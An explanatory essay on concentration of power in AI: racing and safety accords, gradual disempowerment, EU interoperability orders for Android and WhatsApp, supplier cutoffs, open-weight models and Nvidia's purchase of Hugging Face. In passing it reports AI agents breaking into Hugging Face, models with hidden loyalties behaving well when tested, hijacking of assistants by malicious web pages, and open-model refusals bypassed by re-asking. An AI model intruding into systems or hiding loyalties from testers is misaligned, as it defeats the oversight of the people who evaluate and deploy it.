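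It made sense not to give everyone the model at once, because attackers could have used it before anyone had fixed the bugs. But whoever chooses the partners decides which companies get protection first. If a bank on the list fixed its software in May and a rival had to wait until July, the rival would be exposed for two extra months. A public body could reduce this power by hearing appeals and by setting both the criteria for access and a date when the restriction ends unless someone renews it.

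Who has access inside each company also matters. Forethought expects developers to restrict the most dangerous capabilities more tightly as those capabilities grow, even for employees, while chief executives and heads of state demand exemptions. A rule that protects the public from a dangerous system could then leave only a handful of people able to use it. The system's security therefore has to hold against senior executives, which probably means no single person can switch off the access records or approve their own request for access.

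### Slowing down together

In the racing model, teams could avoid the danger by agreeing to be careful. In the harsh race, each of the five teams ends up with a safety level of 0.20. Each has a one-in-five chance of winning, and the winner's AI has a 20% chance of working, so the race is worth 0.04 to each team. If all five agreed to full safety, each would still have a one-in-five chance of winning, but the winner's AI would always work, so the race would be worth 0.20 to each team.

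The agreement would be hard to keep. A team that secretly cut its safety level from 1.00 to 0.99 would gain about 0.01 from its better chance of winning and lose only 0.002 from the added risk. Every team benefits from the agreement but also has a reason to cheat, so the teams need some way to see what the others are doing.

AI companies came closer to such an agreement in September 2026. According to Townhall, more than 1,300 employees of leading laboratories signed a letter urging the industry to "pace the frontier" after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI capabilities to advance more slowly. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported him within days, as did Elon Musk.

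Competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, which usually forbids agreements to limit output. Townhall mentions a petition for an exemption and calls it dubious. A narrow exemption may be justified for safety tests, incident reports and the timing of the most dangerous training. It should exclude prices, customers and the content of answers, because companies that meet to discuss safety could otherwise agree on which embarrassing facts their assistants leave out.

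On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed an accord at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord doesn't appear to require anyone to slow down. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, points out that the Super Intelligence Force Trump set up has no statutory authority.

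Officials and the companies met again on 3 December to set dates. The signatories are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. They agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also "aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance by the same January date. TNOnline's *EUA* adds that they will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

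An auditor could notice a company skimping on safety, which would make cheating less tempting. But each company hires its own auditor, and no public authority can force the company to act on the findings. The published milestones also deal only with model safety, such as whether models enter computer systems unexpectedly. None restricts who inside a company may use its strongest models, or how much of a country's information one company may supply.

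Developers can also make promises about power, but some are much easier for outsiders to check than others. Forethought wants each developer's published rules to forbid its AI from helping with a coup. Independent testers can check how a model responds to requests for such help, though a model with a hidden loyalty might behave well during a test. They can't check from outside whether a chief executive has a version without those rules. To check that, an auditor would need access records and the right to report a problem to someone other than the chief executive. A general promise that AI will benefit everyone is the hardest to check, because nobody has said what would break it.

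Governments can achieve more by writing such terms into contracts, which courts can enforce. A defence ministry could refuse to buy from a supplier that didn't let auditors look for secret loyalties. This works best while the ministry can buy from another supplier.

### How dominance could become permanent

A dominant system is less worrying if people can replace it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains how people might lose that ability without a coup or a sudden leap in AI.

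"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people's work. Labour receives about 60% of US national income, a share that has stayed steady for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, workers would earn less and have less to spend. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to citizens whose work it no longer needed.

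Firms that kept people in charge might lose to faster firms that didn't. Young people would stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make AI even harder to do without. Voters could try to intervene, but the companies that gained from the change would have more money to spend on politics and shaping public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose the ability to influence what happens to them, and say nobody has a plausible plan to prevent it.

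Having several AI developers wouldn't by itself stop AI from replacing workers. Ten competing systems could replace as many workers as one, and competition between the firms that buy them helps drive the process. Rivals would still help people see what was happening, because if one company's assistant played down the loss of jobs, another's might not.

There are good reasons to doubt the full argument. Labour's share of income survived electricity and computers, although Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI may also take the new jobs that earlier machines created. People who lost their wages would still have votes, and many would have savings or pensions invested in the companies that gained. Governments could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, and could require a human judge or doctor where they thought it mattered. Each step in the argument is plausible, but a permanent loss requires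 most of them to happen in most countries, with no country reversing them. The paper describes how this could happen but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

The worry has spread beyond academics. Common Dreams reports that Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. He thinks a good outcome is possible but would probably require the whole industry to change course.

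Less extreme versions of the problem could happen much sooner. Suppose a benefits office has 20 caseworkers who can decide a claim without its AI assistant. Three leave each year, and their replacements learn only to approve what the assistant recommends. Training someone to work unaided takes a year, and each experienced caseworker can train two people at a time. After three years the office still has 11 who can work unaided, and could get back to 20 within a year. After six years it has two, and would need three years to get back to 20. After seven it has none and would have to find teachers elsewhere, but there might not be any if every other office had bought the same assistant at the same time.

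A developer with 5% of users still has engineers, computers and a working model, so it can grow if the leader fails. Once it closes, its engineers take other jobs, and a newcomer has to raise the full cost of training a model before it has any customers. Investors would also know that the leader could cut its prices as soon as a newcomer tried to compete. A regulator that waits until only one developer is left may have the legal power to break it up, but customers would have no competitor to move to.

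## Keeping rival assistants reachable

A developer with a good model can still lose users if another company controls the phone software or messaging service they would use to reach it. Google makes both Gemini and Android, which runs on about 60% of European users' phones. Meta owns WhatsApp and has its own assistant, Meta AI. Either company can make its assistant much easier to use than a rival's without improving the assistant itself.

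### How an owner shuts rivals out

The mildest method is the default, the assistant that opens unless the user changes a setting. Suppose the homeowner gets a quote for her heat pump by email. She holds down the home button, and Gemini opens on top of the message. To ask another assistant, she has to open a second app and copy the email into it. She might do that for a £12,000 quote, but not for most of her everyday questions.

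An owner can also reserve some of the phone's functions for itself. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, Gemini had almost exclusive use of voice activation on Android and of the means to act in other apps. Favouring one's own product in this way is called self-preferencing. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) reports that the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million in July 2026 in two cases, one of them about self-preferencing in its search results.

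If a rival reaches its users through a service run by the dominant system's owner, the owner can charge for access or withdraw it. A user's history with her current assistant can also keep her from switching. After a year it has stored the age of her house, her budget and the name of her plumber. A new assistant has none of this, so its first answers may be worse even if its model is better, and she may blame the model.

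All these obstacles add to the time and effort of switching. If someone spends three hours moving to a better assistant that saves her a minute a day, she recovers that time after 180 days. Few people would bother, though most would gain over several years.

### Eleven functions on Android

The EU's Digital Markets Act sets duties for gatekeepers, the large platform companies that the European Commission designates as controlling access between businesses and users. One duty is interoperability, which requires a gatekeeper to let rival products use the same device functions as its own. On 16 July 2026 the Commission specified what this duty requires of Google for AI services on Android. The decision is binding, but it doesn't find that Google broke the law or impose a fine.

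| Function | What a rival assistant will be able to do | May Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Home-button press | Open when the user holds the button | No |
| Always-on wake word | Respond to its own spoken name, even with the screen off | No |
| Central access to app data | Search data that apps store on the phone and agree to share | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | Suggest things unprompted, based on what the user is doing | Yes |
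| Ambient data | Use the live microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Structured integration | Carry out set tasks in other apps, such as sending a message | Yes |
| Screen automation | Operate other apps in the background as a person would | Yes |
| System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
| Installed models | Call on models already on the phone, such as Google's Gemini Nano | No |
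| Own models | Install and run its own model under the conditions Google's enjoy | No |
| Background execution | Keep working when the user is doing something else | No |

Google must provide all of this free, on other manufacturers' Android phones as well as its own. It can't reserve the functions for the default assistant, and it must give rivals any improvements as soon as its own services get them. Users must still consent before an assistant gets access.

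For someone who wants a second opinion, the right to run a separate model matters more than the right to use Google's. A rival assistant that uses Gemini Nano will be quick and work offline, but it will probably repeat Gemini Nano's mistakes.

Google has to deliver nearly everything with Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It has until Android 19, or 1 August 2028 at the latest, to let phones listen for several assistants' wake words at once. The later deadline is unfortunate because this feature would do the most to help people keep two assistants in regular use.

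### Who certifies the rivals

The five functions that may need certification let an assistant read private data or act on the user's behalf. Such products are worth checking because if a malicious web page took control of an assistant that can operate a banking app, the user could lose her savings.

Google must publish draft terms for certification by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May. It must accept applications from then on, and each assessment may take no more than four weeks. The Commission says independent third parties will certify assistants along with Google. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) raises concerns about this arrangement because Google approves the certifiers, can revoke a certificate and appoints the body that hears appeals. Google can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could seriously harm users.

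Some of the criteria are vague. For example, two honest engineers could disagree about whether an assistant is "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Wolters Kluwer points out that in an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission refused to let a gatekeeper decide which companies could benefit from interoperability. The Commission may think that assistants that act by themselves are riskier than the headphones and watches in that case, but a certifier chosen by a public body would have addressed the security concern without giving Google a say over its competitors.

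Outsiders will also see less of Google's progress than the Commission first proposed. The April draft required public versions of all Google's reports, including monthly ones. The final decision automatically requires one only for the final report on each function, so a rival may not learn of a problem until after the deadline.

Even if no one openly refuses a rival access, its assistant could be slower or less reliable on the phone. A regulator could test for this by giving Gemini and a rival the same 100 errands, first on a laptop where neither has special access and then on an Android phone. Suppose both complete 80 on the laptop, but on the phone Gemini completes 85 and the rival 55. The rival's model probably wouldn't be the cause, since it did as well as Gemini on the laptop. The regulator should also record how many assistants applied for certification, how long each waited, and whether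 Gemini would pass the certification test.

### What Google's searchers click

On the same day, the Commission specified how Google must share search data with rivals. Search engines use data from their users to improve results. If most people who search for a boiler fault skip the first result and click the fourth, the engine can move the fourth one up. An assistant that searches the web depends on the same kind of data, and no rival can collect as much of it as Google.

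Google had offered such data since March 2024, but hardly anyone bought it. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) explains why. The data included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words within 13 months. It came out once a quarter, was on average four and a half months old, and gave no location more precise than the country. According to PPC Land, the Commission found that Google's first offer removed 90% to 100% of unique queries.

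The 90% is a share of different queries. The share of searches removed was smaller, because the filter kept the queries people repeat most. Suppose people make 1,000 searches. Ten popular queries account for 40 searches each, and the other 600 searches are each worded differently. A filter that keeps only queries made at least 30 times removes 600 of the 610 different queries, or 98%, but only 60% of the searches. The loss is still serious, because a rival needs help with rare queries like "heat pump 1930 semi narrow pipes", which the filter would almost certainly remove, while any search engine can find good pages about "heat pump".

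Rijo reports that the new terms give rivals daily records with more precise locations, for five years instead of three, at a price based on Google's costs. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) says that AI chatbots with a search function are eligible and that sharing must start in January 2027. Search Engine Journal reports that companies may use the data to improve their search but not to train general AI models, and that some rare or lengthy queries will still be left out. So the order may help an assistant find better web pages, but it won't help anyone build a different underlying model.

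Sharing Google's click data could even make rivals more alike. The data records what people clicked among results that Google had chosen and ranked. An engine that learned mainly from those clicks would tend to pick the same pages, including the same bad ones. A regulator could check for this by measuring how much rivals' sources overlap with Google's before the rivals receive the data and again a year later.

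### Google's security objection

Google says the data-sharing order lacks adequate safeguards and that searchers haven't knowingly consented, as Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reports. It also argues that Android is already open to other services. Google took the Commission to court on 29 September and asked the court to suspend the data-sharing order in the meantime, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026).

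The privacy objection is serious, since people type things into a search box that they wouldn't tell a friend. The Commission's answer combines changes to the data, contracts that forbid recipients to re-identify anyone, and independent audits. European Law Blog's *Overlapping GDPR and DMA Competences to Assess Anonymisation* finds two weak points. The duty to anonymise protects the person who searched, but a query may also name somebody else, such as a neighbour, whose information can remain personal data. Nobody has settled, either, what happens if a national data protection authority later finds the safeguards insufficient.

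Before it shares any data, Google may also assess whether a recipient poses a serious security or data protection risk. This precaution is sensible, but it lets Google object to sharing data with its own competitors. If many companies applied and few received data, or if small companies waited much longer than large ones, the regulator would have grounds to ask Google why.

Macfarlanes thinks Google has a better case for suspension than ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had when it sought unsuccessfully to suspend its designation as a gatekeeper. Google can't recall data once it has shared it, even if it later wins. But it must also prove that the harm would be serious, and the court will weigh that harm against the public interest in enforcing the law. In similar cases the court ruled within about three months, so a ruling would come close to the January start date.

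### Apple's missing Siri

A duty of equal access doesn't oblige the owner to offer a function at all. On 8 June 2026 Apple introduced Siri AI, a new version of its assistant, and announced that EU users wouldn't get it on iPhones or iPads with that year's software. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), the company blames regulators for rejecting every solution it proposed. Apple does offer Siri AI in the EU on Macs, whose software the European Commission hasn't designated under the Digital Markets Act.

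One proposal was a "Trusted System Agent" that would give other assistants secure access to the same functions within 18 months, according to Punto Informatico's *Braccio di ferro tra Apple e UE*. The Commission rejected the plan, calling it an excuse for delay. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said Apple was "simply unable to develop interoperability solutions" that met European privacy and security standards, according to Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*.

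Outsiders can't judge from these statements whether the technical problem is real, and Apple has a motive to exaggerate it. Mark Gurman of Bloomberg thinks Apple hopes that frustrated customers will turn against the EU's rules. However, a company does have more to secure if it must open a new assistant's deepest functions to third parties on the day of release. Stan (2026) notes in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* that Apple has given no date, and Gurman doesn't expect Siri AI in the EU before 2027.

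In the short run, the law has left Europeans with one fewer assistant on their iPhones. They can still install ChatGPT or Claude, and because Apple's next models are based on Gemini, its assistant would have been a less independent second opinion than its separate brand suggests. The more lasting danger is that voters may blame interoperability for making their phones worse if each new function reaches Europe a year late. A regulator could track these delays by publishing a list of the functions that each gatekeeper offers elsewhere but withholds locally, with dates and both sides' explanations.

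### A ban on WhatsApp, then a fee

Until mid-January 2026, people could talk to ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Perplexity and several smaller assistants on WhatsApp, alongside their chats with friends. The companies behind these assistants used a paid channel that Meta provides for businesses. Meta had encouraged AI services on WhatsApp and given some of them technical help, according to Mondaq's account of the Turkish case.

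On 15 October 2025, Meta changed its terms to bar companies whose main service on WhatsApp was an AI assistant. The ban applied immediately to new assistants and from 15 January 2026 to those already on WhatsApp. A shop could still use AI to answer its customers. Meta AI stayed in the app, with an icon that Turkish users couldn't remove.

The Commission opened an investigation in December and warned in February that it might intervene before the investigation ended. In March Meta let rivals back in for a fee. The Commission's preliminary view was that the fee excluded them just as the ban had, according to Mondaq's analysis of the EU case. On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore the old terms, free of charge, within five working days.

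The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its yearly worldwide turnover, or up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors" but gave no figures (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*).

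Invented numbers show how a fee can work as a ban. Suppose an assistant earns 30p a month from the average WhatsApp user, spends 10p on running its model for her, and sends her 100 replies. If Meta charges 1p per reply, the assistant pays £1 and loses 80p on her every month. With a million such users it would lose £800,000 a month, so success would only make things worse. The highest fee it could bear is

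(revenue − other costs) / number of replies,

which here is (30p − 10p) / 100, or 0.2p.

If Meta charged Meta AI the same penny as its rivals, it could claim to treat everyone alike, but it would be paying itself, at no cost to the group. The useful test is whether an assistant with Meta AI's revenue and costs could pay the fee to an outside company and stay in business. A regulator needs Meta's figures to run this test, which is a reason to demand them at the start.

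Meta replied that the order lets "some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free, at the expense of European businesses that pay for it. This objection has some merit, because carrying messages costs money and OpenAI can afford to pay. But a flat fee hurts small companies most. If OpenAI could pay and five small developers couldn't, users would be left with two familiar assistants instead of seven, even though Meta hadn't banned any of them.

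### What the regulators decided about the fee

The Commission's reasons became public on 20 October 2026. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified keeping them out, and that the fee had restored meaningful access.

Turkey's competition board reached a similar view in a parallel case. It found that Meta AI had quickly gained more users through WhatsApp than some rivals that had been there much longer. It also worried that Meta AI would keep learning from those users while its rivals could not. Italy and Brazil had already issued interim orders about the same ban.

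The remedies treat price differently. The EU's interim order makes access free, which anyone can verify, but critics can accuse the Commission of subsidising OpenAI. The search-data order lets Google recover its costs, so someone has to audit them. The Turkish board told Meta to let rivals in without making their service "practically or economically unviable". That covers hidden technical obstacles as well as fees, but the two sides may argue for months about what is viable. Meta has one month to comply after it receives the board's full reasons.

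The Commission couldn't use the Digital Markets Act against Meta because none of the Act's listed duties applied. The Act requires WhatsApp to open itself to rival messaging services, but not to AI assistants. The Commission relied instead on ordinary competition law, which makes it easier to challenge a company for withdrawing access than for never granting it. A company that expects to launch its own assistant may therefore decide that it is safer never to give others access.

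A court could also suspend the order. In 2001 the Commission imposed interim measures on the data company IMS Health, and a court suspended them within a few months. Even if the order stands, rival assistants may not come back. A small company that closed its service in January may have no staff left to reopen it, even with free access to WhatsApp. After Meta's five days had run out, Mondaq noted that nobody had publicly confirmed whether access had been restored. A regulator could find out in an afternoon by messaging every assistant that had been on WhatsApp before the ban.

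### A supplier that changes its mind

Some AI companies reach users through products that offer several models. Cursor, a popular programming tool, let users choose among models from different companies. SpaceX, which also owns xAI and its Grok assistant, completed its purchase of Cursor in mid-August 2026 for $60 billion.

On 28 August OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November. It also said it would give Cursor no new models. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says OpenAI couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms.

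OpenAI didn't go through with its plan to cut the SpaceX-owned tool's access to its models. It extended the deadline on 12 November and announced a new agreement on 2 December. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, keeps OpenAI's models and gains the most capable ones, with stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use them. Neither company published the financial terms, and OpenAI didn't explain why it had changed its mind.

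Programmers lost nothing in the end, but for three months they couldn't know that. The case also shows that a supplier can have a respectable reason to cut off a customer, so banning cutoffs altogether would go too far. A rule requiring notice is easier to defend. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice (about 54 working days), the longest its contract provided for. That is enough for an office that needs 30 working days to approve and test a replacement, but not for one that needs 90. An office should find out how long it needs before it signs a contract.

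The new owner could now do what the supplier threatened to do. Grok Build says it is committed to offering many companies' models, but SpaceX earns more when programmers choose Grok. It could make Grok the default, or give it new features first, while still offering every rival model. An institution that uses such a tool could record which model its staff get by default.

### Defaults for sale

American courts have dealt mainly with Google's contracts. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta, who had found that Google held an illegal monopoly in search, barred the company from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine, its Chrome browser, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. A phone maker that installs Gemini can therefore install a competing assistant too. Mehta also ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors. He didn't make it sell Chrome, and he let it keep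 paying for favourable placement. A later ruling limited default deals to one year. Google appealed in January 2026.

Rivals can bid regularly if deals are yearly, but they may lose every time. Suppose the default position on a phone brings a million users, and the leading assistant earns £6 a year from each while its rival earns £4. The rival can't bid more than £4 million without losing money, so the leader can win by offering slightly more and still keep almost £2 million. The default then never changes hands, even though nothing in the contract is exclusive. The EU's Android order leaves phone makers free to sell the default position.

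Choice screens let the user, rather than the phone maker, pick the default. According to Macfarlanes, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has proposed that Google regularly show them to Android and Chrome users, and its latest draft adds qualifying AI assistants to the list of search engines.

### Choosing, being switched and being paid to try

Hunt Allcott and colleagues tested several of these ideas on American computer users in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025). They required some Google users to choose a search engine, changed the default for others to Microsoft's Bing, and paid others to use Bing for two weeks.

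Very few people switched to Bing when a choice screen made them pick a search engine, so the trouble of changing a setting was probably not the main thing holding them back. Changing the default had a larger effect, because many people never changed it back. People whom the researchers paid to try Bing tended to think better of it afterwards, and a sizeable minority wanted to keep it.

The results suggest that many people stayed with Google partly because they underestimated a product they had hardly used. A choice screen doesn't correct that mistake, since it shows them a name they already have an opinion about. The Beijing students had also ignored free access until someone gave them a reason to look.

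A changed default is harder to interpret, because people who stay with Bing may like it or may not have noticed the change. A government that used defaults to spread users among assistants would probably succeed, but it would rely on the same inattention as a dominant company does, and could leave people with a worse product. A paid trial costs more but shows more respect for their judgement.

Findings about web search may also not apply well to AI assistants. In two weeks, people can tell whether an assistant is fast and pleasant, but they probably won't discover that it gets one drug interaction in fifty wrong. A trial could include a few questions on which the two assistants are known to differ, with evidence for the right answer, so that people learn something about accuracy too.

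A regulator also has to decide what counts as success. Suppose 30 of 100 people leave assistant A and use only B. B's share rises by 30 percentage points, but each person still relies on only one assistant. If the same 30 people keep A and take a tenth of their questions to B, B's share of questions rises by only 3 points, but 30 people can now compare the two assistants' answers. The second result would look like a failure if judged by market share, which competition authorities usually watch.

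### Taking your history with you

Portability means a user can move her history, preferences and stored context from one assistant to another. ChatGPT lets people download their past conversations as a file, and Claude can import a summary of what another assistant has stored about a user. The user asks the old assistant to write the summary, then pastes it into Claude. European data protection law also gives people a right to a machine-readable copy of data they have supplied to a company, but regulators' guidance excludes what the company has inferred from that data.

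A file of old chats isn't enough to recreate a working assistant. It doesn't include the permission to read her calendar, the link to her supermarket account or the reminder to service the boiler each October, so she has to set these up again. It also leaves out adjustments the provider has made but not put into words, such as ranking cheaper products first because she usually buys them. The Turkish board noticed a similar problem in WhatsApp itself, where people stay partly because they can't move their old messages to another service.

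The Android order offers a partial way around this. From August 2027, a new assistant could learn about the homeowner from the apps on her phone, if she and those apps allow it, without needing data from the old assistant. It would find the installer's quote in her email, but not the conversation in which she worked out what she could afford.

Moving an assistant's memory to a new assistant can also carry over its mistakes. Suppose the old assistant wrongly recorded that a user's house has cavity walls. If she pastes its summary into the new one, both will recommend filling the cavity, and she will take their agreement as confirmation. Even if the two models were trained separately, they are relying on the same false note. Someone who wants an independent second opinion can read the summary before moving it, or ask the new assistant important questions without it.

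### Shared protocols for agents

An agent, an assistant that carries out tasks by itself, needs connections to shops, banks and calendars. If five assistants each need a separate connection to each of 200 businesses, programmers have to build 1,000 connections. A small developer may never finish its 200, and businesses will build for the most popular assistant first. With one shared protocol, each assistant and each business needs to support it only once, so programmers have to build 205 implementations.

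Two such protocols are in wide use. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol in November 2024 to connect assistants to outside data and tools, and competitors including OpenAI and Google adopted it. In April 2025 Google released Agent2Agent, which lets agents from different companies pass tasks to one another. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software, now hosts both, so neither company controls its protocol alone.

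Open protocols for connecting assistants to services reduce the work a newcomer has to do, but they don't oblige anyone to accept it. A bank can support the protocol and still admit only the two assistants it has approved, and a phone can still stop an agent from running in the background. The protocols also don't carry a user's memory from one assistant to another. A regulator could test how open they are in practice by building a plain, harmless assistant under an unknown name, requesting the same connections as the market leader, and counting how many businesses grant them.

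## Building systems that do not depend on the leader

A small company could win access to every phone, bank and shop and still have no good model to offer. Most organisations cannot afford to train one, so the quickest way to create a rival is to start from a model that someone else has published.

### Running a published model

Suppose a hospital group downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, so patients' records stay in the building. The hospital can train the model further on its own drug guidelines, and nobody outside can raise the price, change the answers overnight or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, describes much the same benefits.

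Published models can also be very cheap. AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on cybersecurity tasks that both always solved. At the companies' advertised prices, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An office that already paid for Opus could run the same tasks on V4-Pro as a check for about 2% more. The saving was smaller with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6. A hospital that ran a model on its own machines would have different costs.

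These models trail the best closed ones by a few months. The figures below come from AISI and from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings.

| What was tested | Open-weight models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI, since January 2026) | The best available | 4 on average |
| 70 short cyber tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| 70 short cyber tasks (AISI) | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 |
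| Simulated attack on a company network (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| Index of cyber capability (Epoch AI, October 2026) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| Understanding photos of furniture assembly (Epoch AI, September 2026) | Open-weight models generally | About 7 |

The general lag is 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It's hard to say whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks for models released between January and September 2025, so the lag has shrunk on its tests. But Epoch AI's general estimate rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. According to The Decoder, when AISI and its American counterpart tested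 a later Chinese model, Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks.

For someone who wants a second opinion on a drug dose, whether the second model learned from the first matters much more than whether it lags by a few months. The Decoder suggests that distillation, training a model on another model's answers, may explain why Kimi K3 did worse on the cyber tests. If Moonshot, its developer, trained it on an American model's answers, a hospital that used Kimi K3 to check that American model could be consulting the same source twice.

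The published models also come from a small group of companies. LeCun's old employer, Meta, has largely stopped publishing its best models, and most of the strongest open-weight ones are now Chinese. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in April 2026, 152 points, and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published in August 2025, 141. A European ministry that wants the best published model may therefore have to accept one that avoids certain subjects, as DeepSeek's R1 did. The ministry can train the model further to answer questions on those subjects, but it first has to find out which ones the model avoids.

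### Nvidia buys the library

Most people who want an open-weight model get it from Hugging Face, where developers share models and data. It holds more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets and has over 18 million users. In September 2026, the chip designer Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. A year earlier, Hugging Face had reportedly turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia because its founders wanted to stay independent (Fortune, 2026).

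Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will stay open to models from every developer and that nobody will have to use Nvidia's chips. It has some reason to keep that promise, since it sells more chips when more people run their own models. But Nvidia is also the largest contributor of models to the site it will own. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) notes that Nvidia will see which models and datasets are in demand, and asks whether it will steer developers towards its own products.

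Nvidia couldn't alter a model that a hospital had already downloaded, but it could change which models appear first in a search, or make those that run best on its chips easier to install. An outsider could check for changes in ranking by recording the results of a hundred common searches before the sale closes, which Nvidia expects in the first half of 2027, and repeating them every month afterwards. An institution that relies on a published model can protect itself more simply by keeping its own copy, though it would still need somewhere to find the next version.

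The US Department of Justice has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture a "fundamental distribution point for AI", according to two people cited in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The questions are part of a longer investigation of Nvidia and may not lead to any action. *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025) lists inquiries into the company in the United States, Britain, the EU, France, South Korea and China. The French authority's concerns included the industry's dependence on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. A laboratory that has written its programs for CUDA must adapt them before switching to another company's chips.

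Dependence on Nvidia concentrates power, because a developer that can't get chips can't train its next model, even if its last one was open. It does little harm to people's ability to check one model's answers against another's, because training on the same brand of chip doesn't cause two models to make the same errors, such as giving the same wrong drug dose.

### Nobody can recall a published model

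The main objection to open weights is that criminals can download them. A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users and fix a safeguard that fails. Once it publishes the weights, it loses these options for good, because anyone can remove the safeguards and pass on copies. The safeguards on the models AISI tested hardly slowed its testers down. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers usually only had to ask again.

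The danger is already real. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could use such fixes to find the flaws in the browser and build working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

LeCun answered the objection at VivaTech, according to French Tech Journal, by comparing people who would block open models to the authorities who resisted the printing press. He thinks it is arrogant to suppose that only a few companies can be trusted with AI, and he pointed out that people learned to deal with the spam and scams that email brought. The printing comparison fits a model that explains chemistry to a schoolgirl, but it fits the Firefox attacks much less well, because a book can't carry out an attack. The email comparison is better, although people had years to build spam filters.

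A more practical reply is that open-weight models trail the closed ones, so defenders with access to closed models have a few months to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get equally capable models without safeguards. Defenders can also use the open models, which helps a small hospital that can't get into a restricted programme. Fortune reports that the heads of Nvidia, Hugging Face and more than twenty other companies signed a letter urging the US government to support open models, though Nvidia and Hugging Face have a commercial interest in that support.

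Both sides have a point, and there are options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. People who want a second opinion don't need the most dangerous models to be published. If developers waited an extra six months before publishing a model with strong cyber skills, open-weight models might be ten months behind the leader instead of four, which would still be close enough to check a benefits letter. But a single general model has both the useful and the dangerous skills, and its developer can't easily publish its knowledge of drugs while withholding its ability to break into networks. A long delay also wouldn't protect defenders if a foreign company published a similar model in the meantime.

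### Models built with public money

A government that doesn't want to depend on what companies choose to publish can pay for a model of its own. Researchers at Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built a model called Apertus and published its training data and code as well as its weights.

Apertus differs from most open-weight models because its training data is public. Suppose Apertus and a commercial assistant give the same wrong drug dose. An auditor can search Apertus's training text for the mistake, whereas with two closed models she could only guess at the cause. If she finds it on a widely copied web page, the commercial developer probably used that page too, and she can warn both developers. If she finds nothing, she has reason to look at the wording of the question or the later stages of training.

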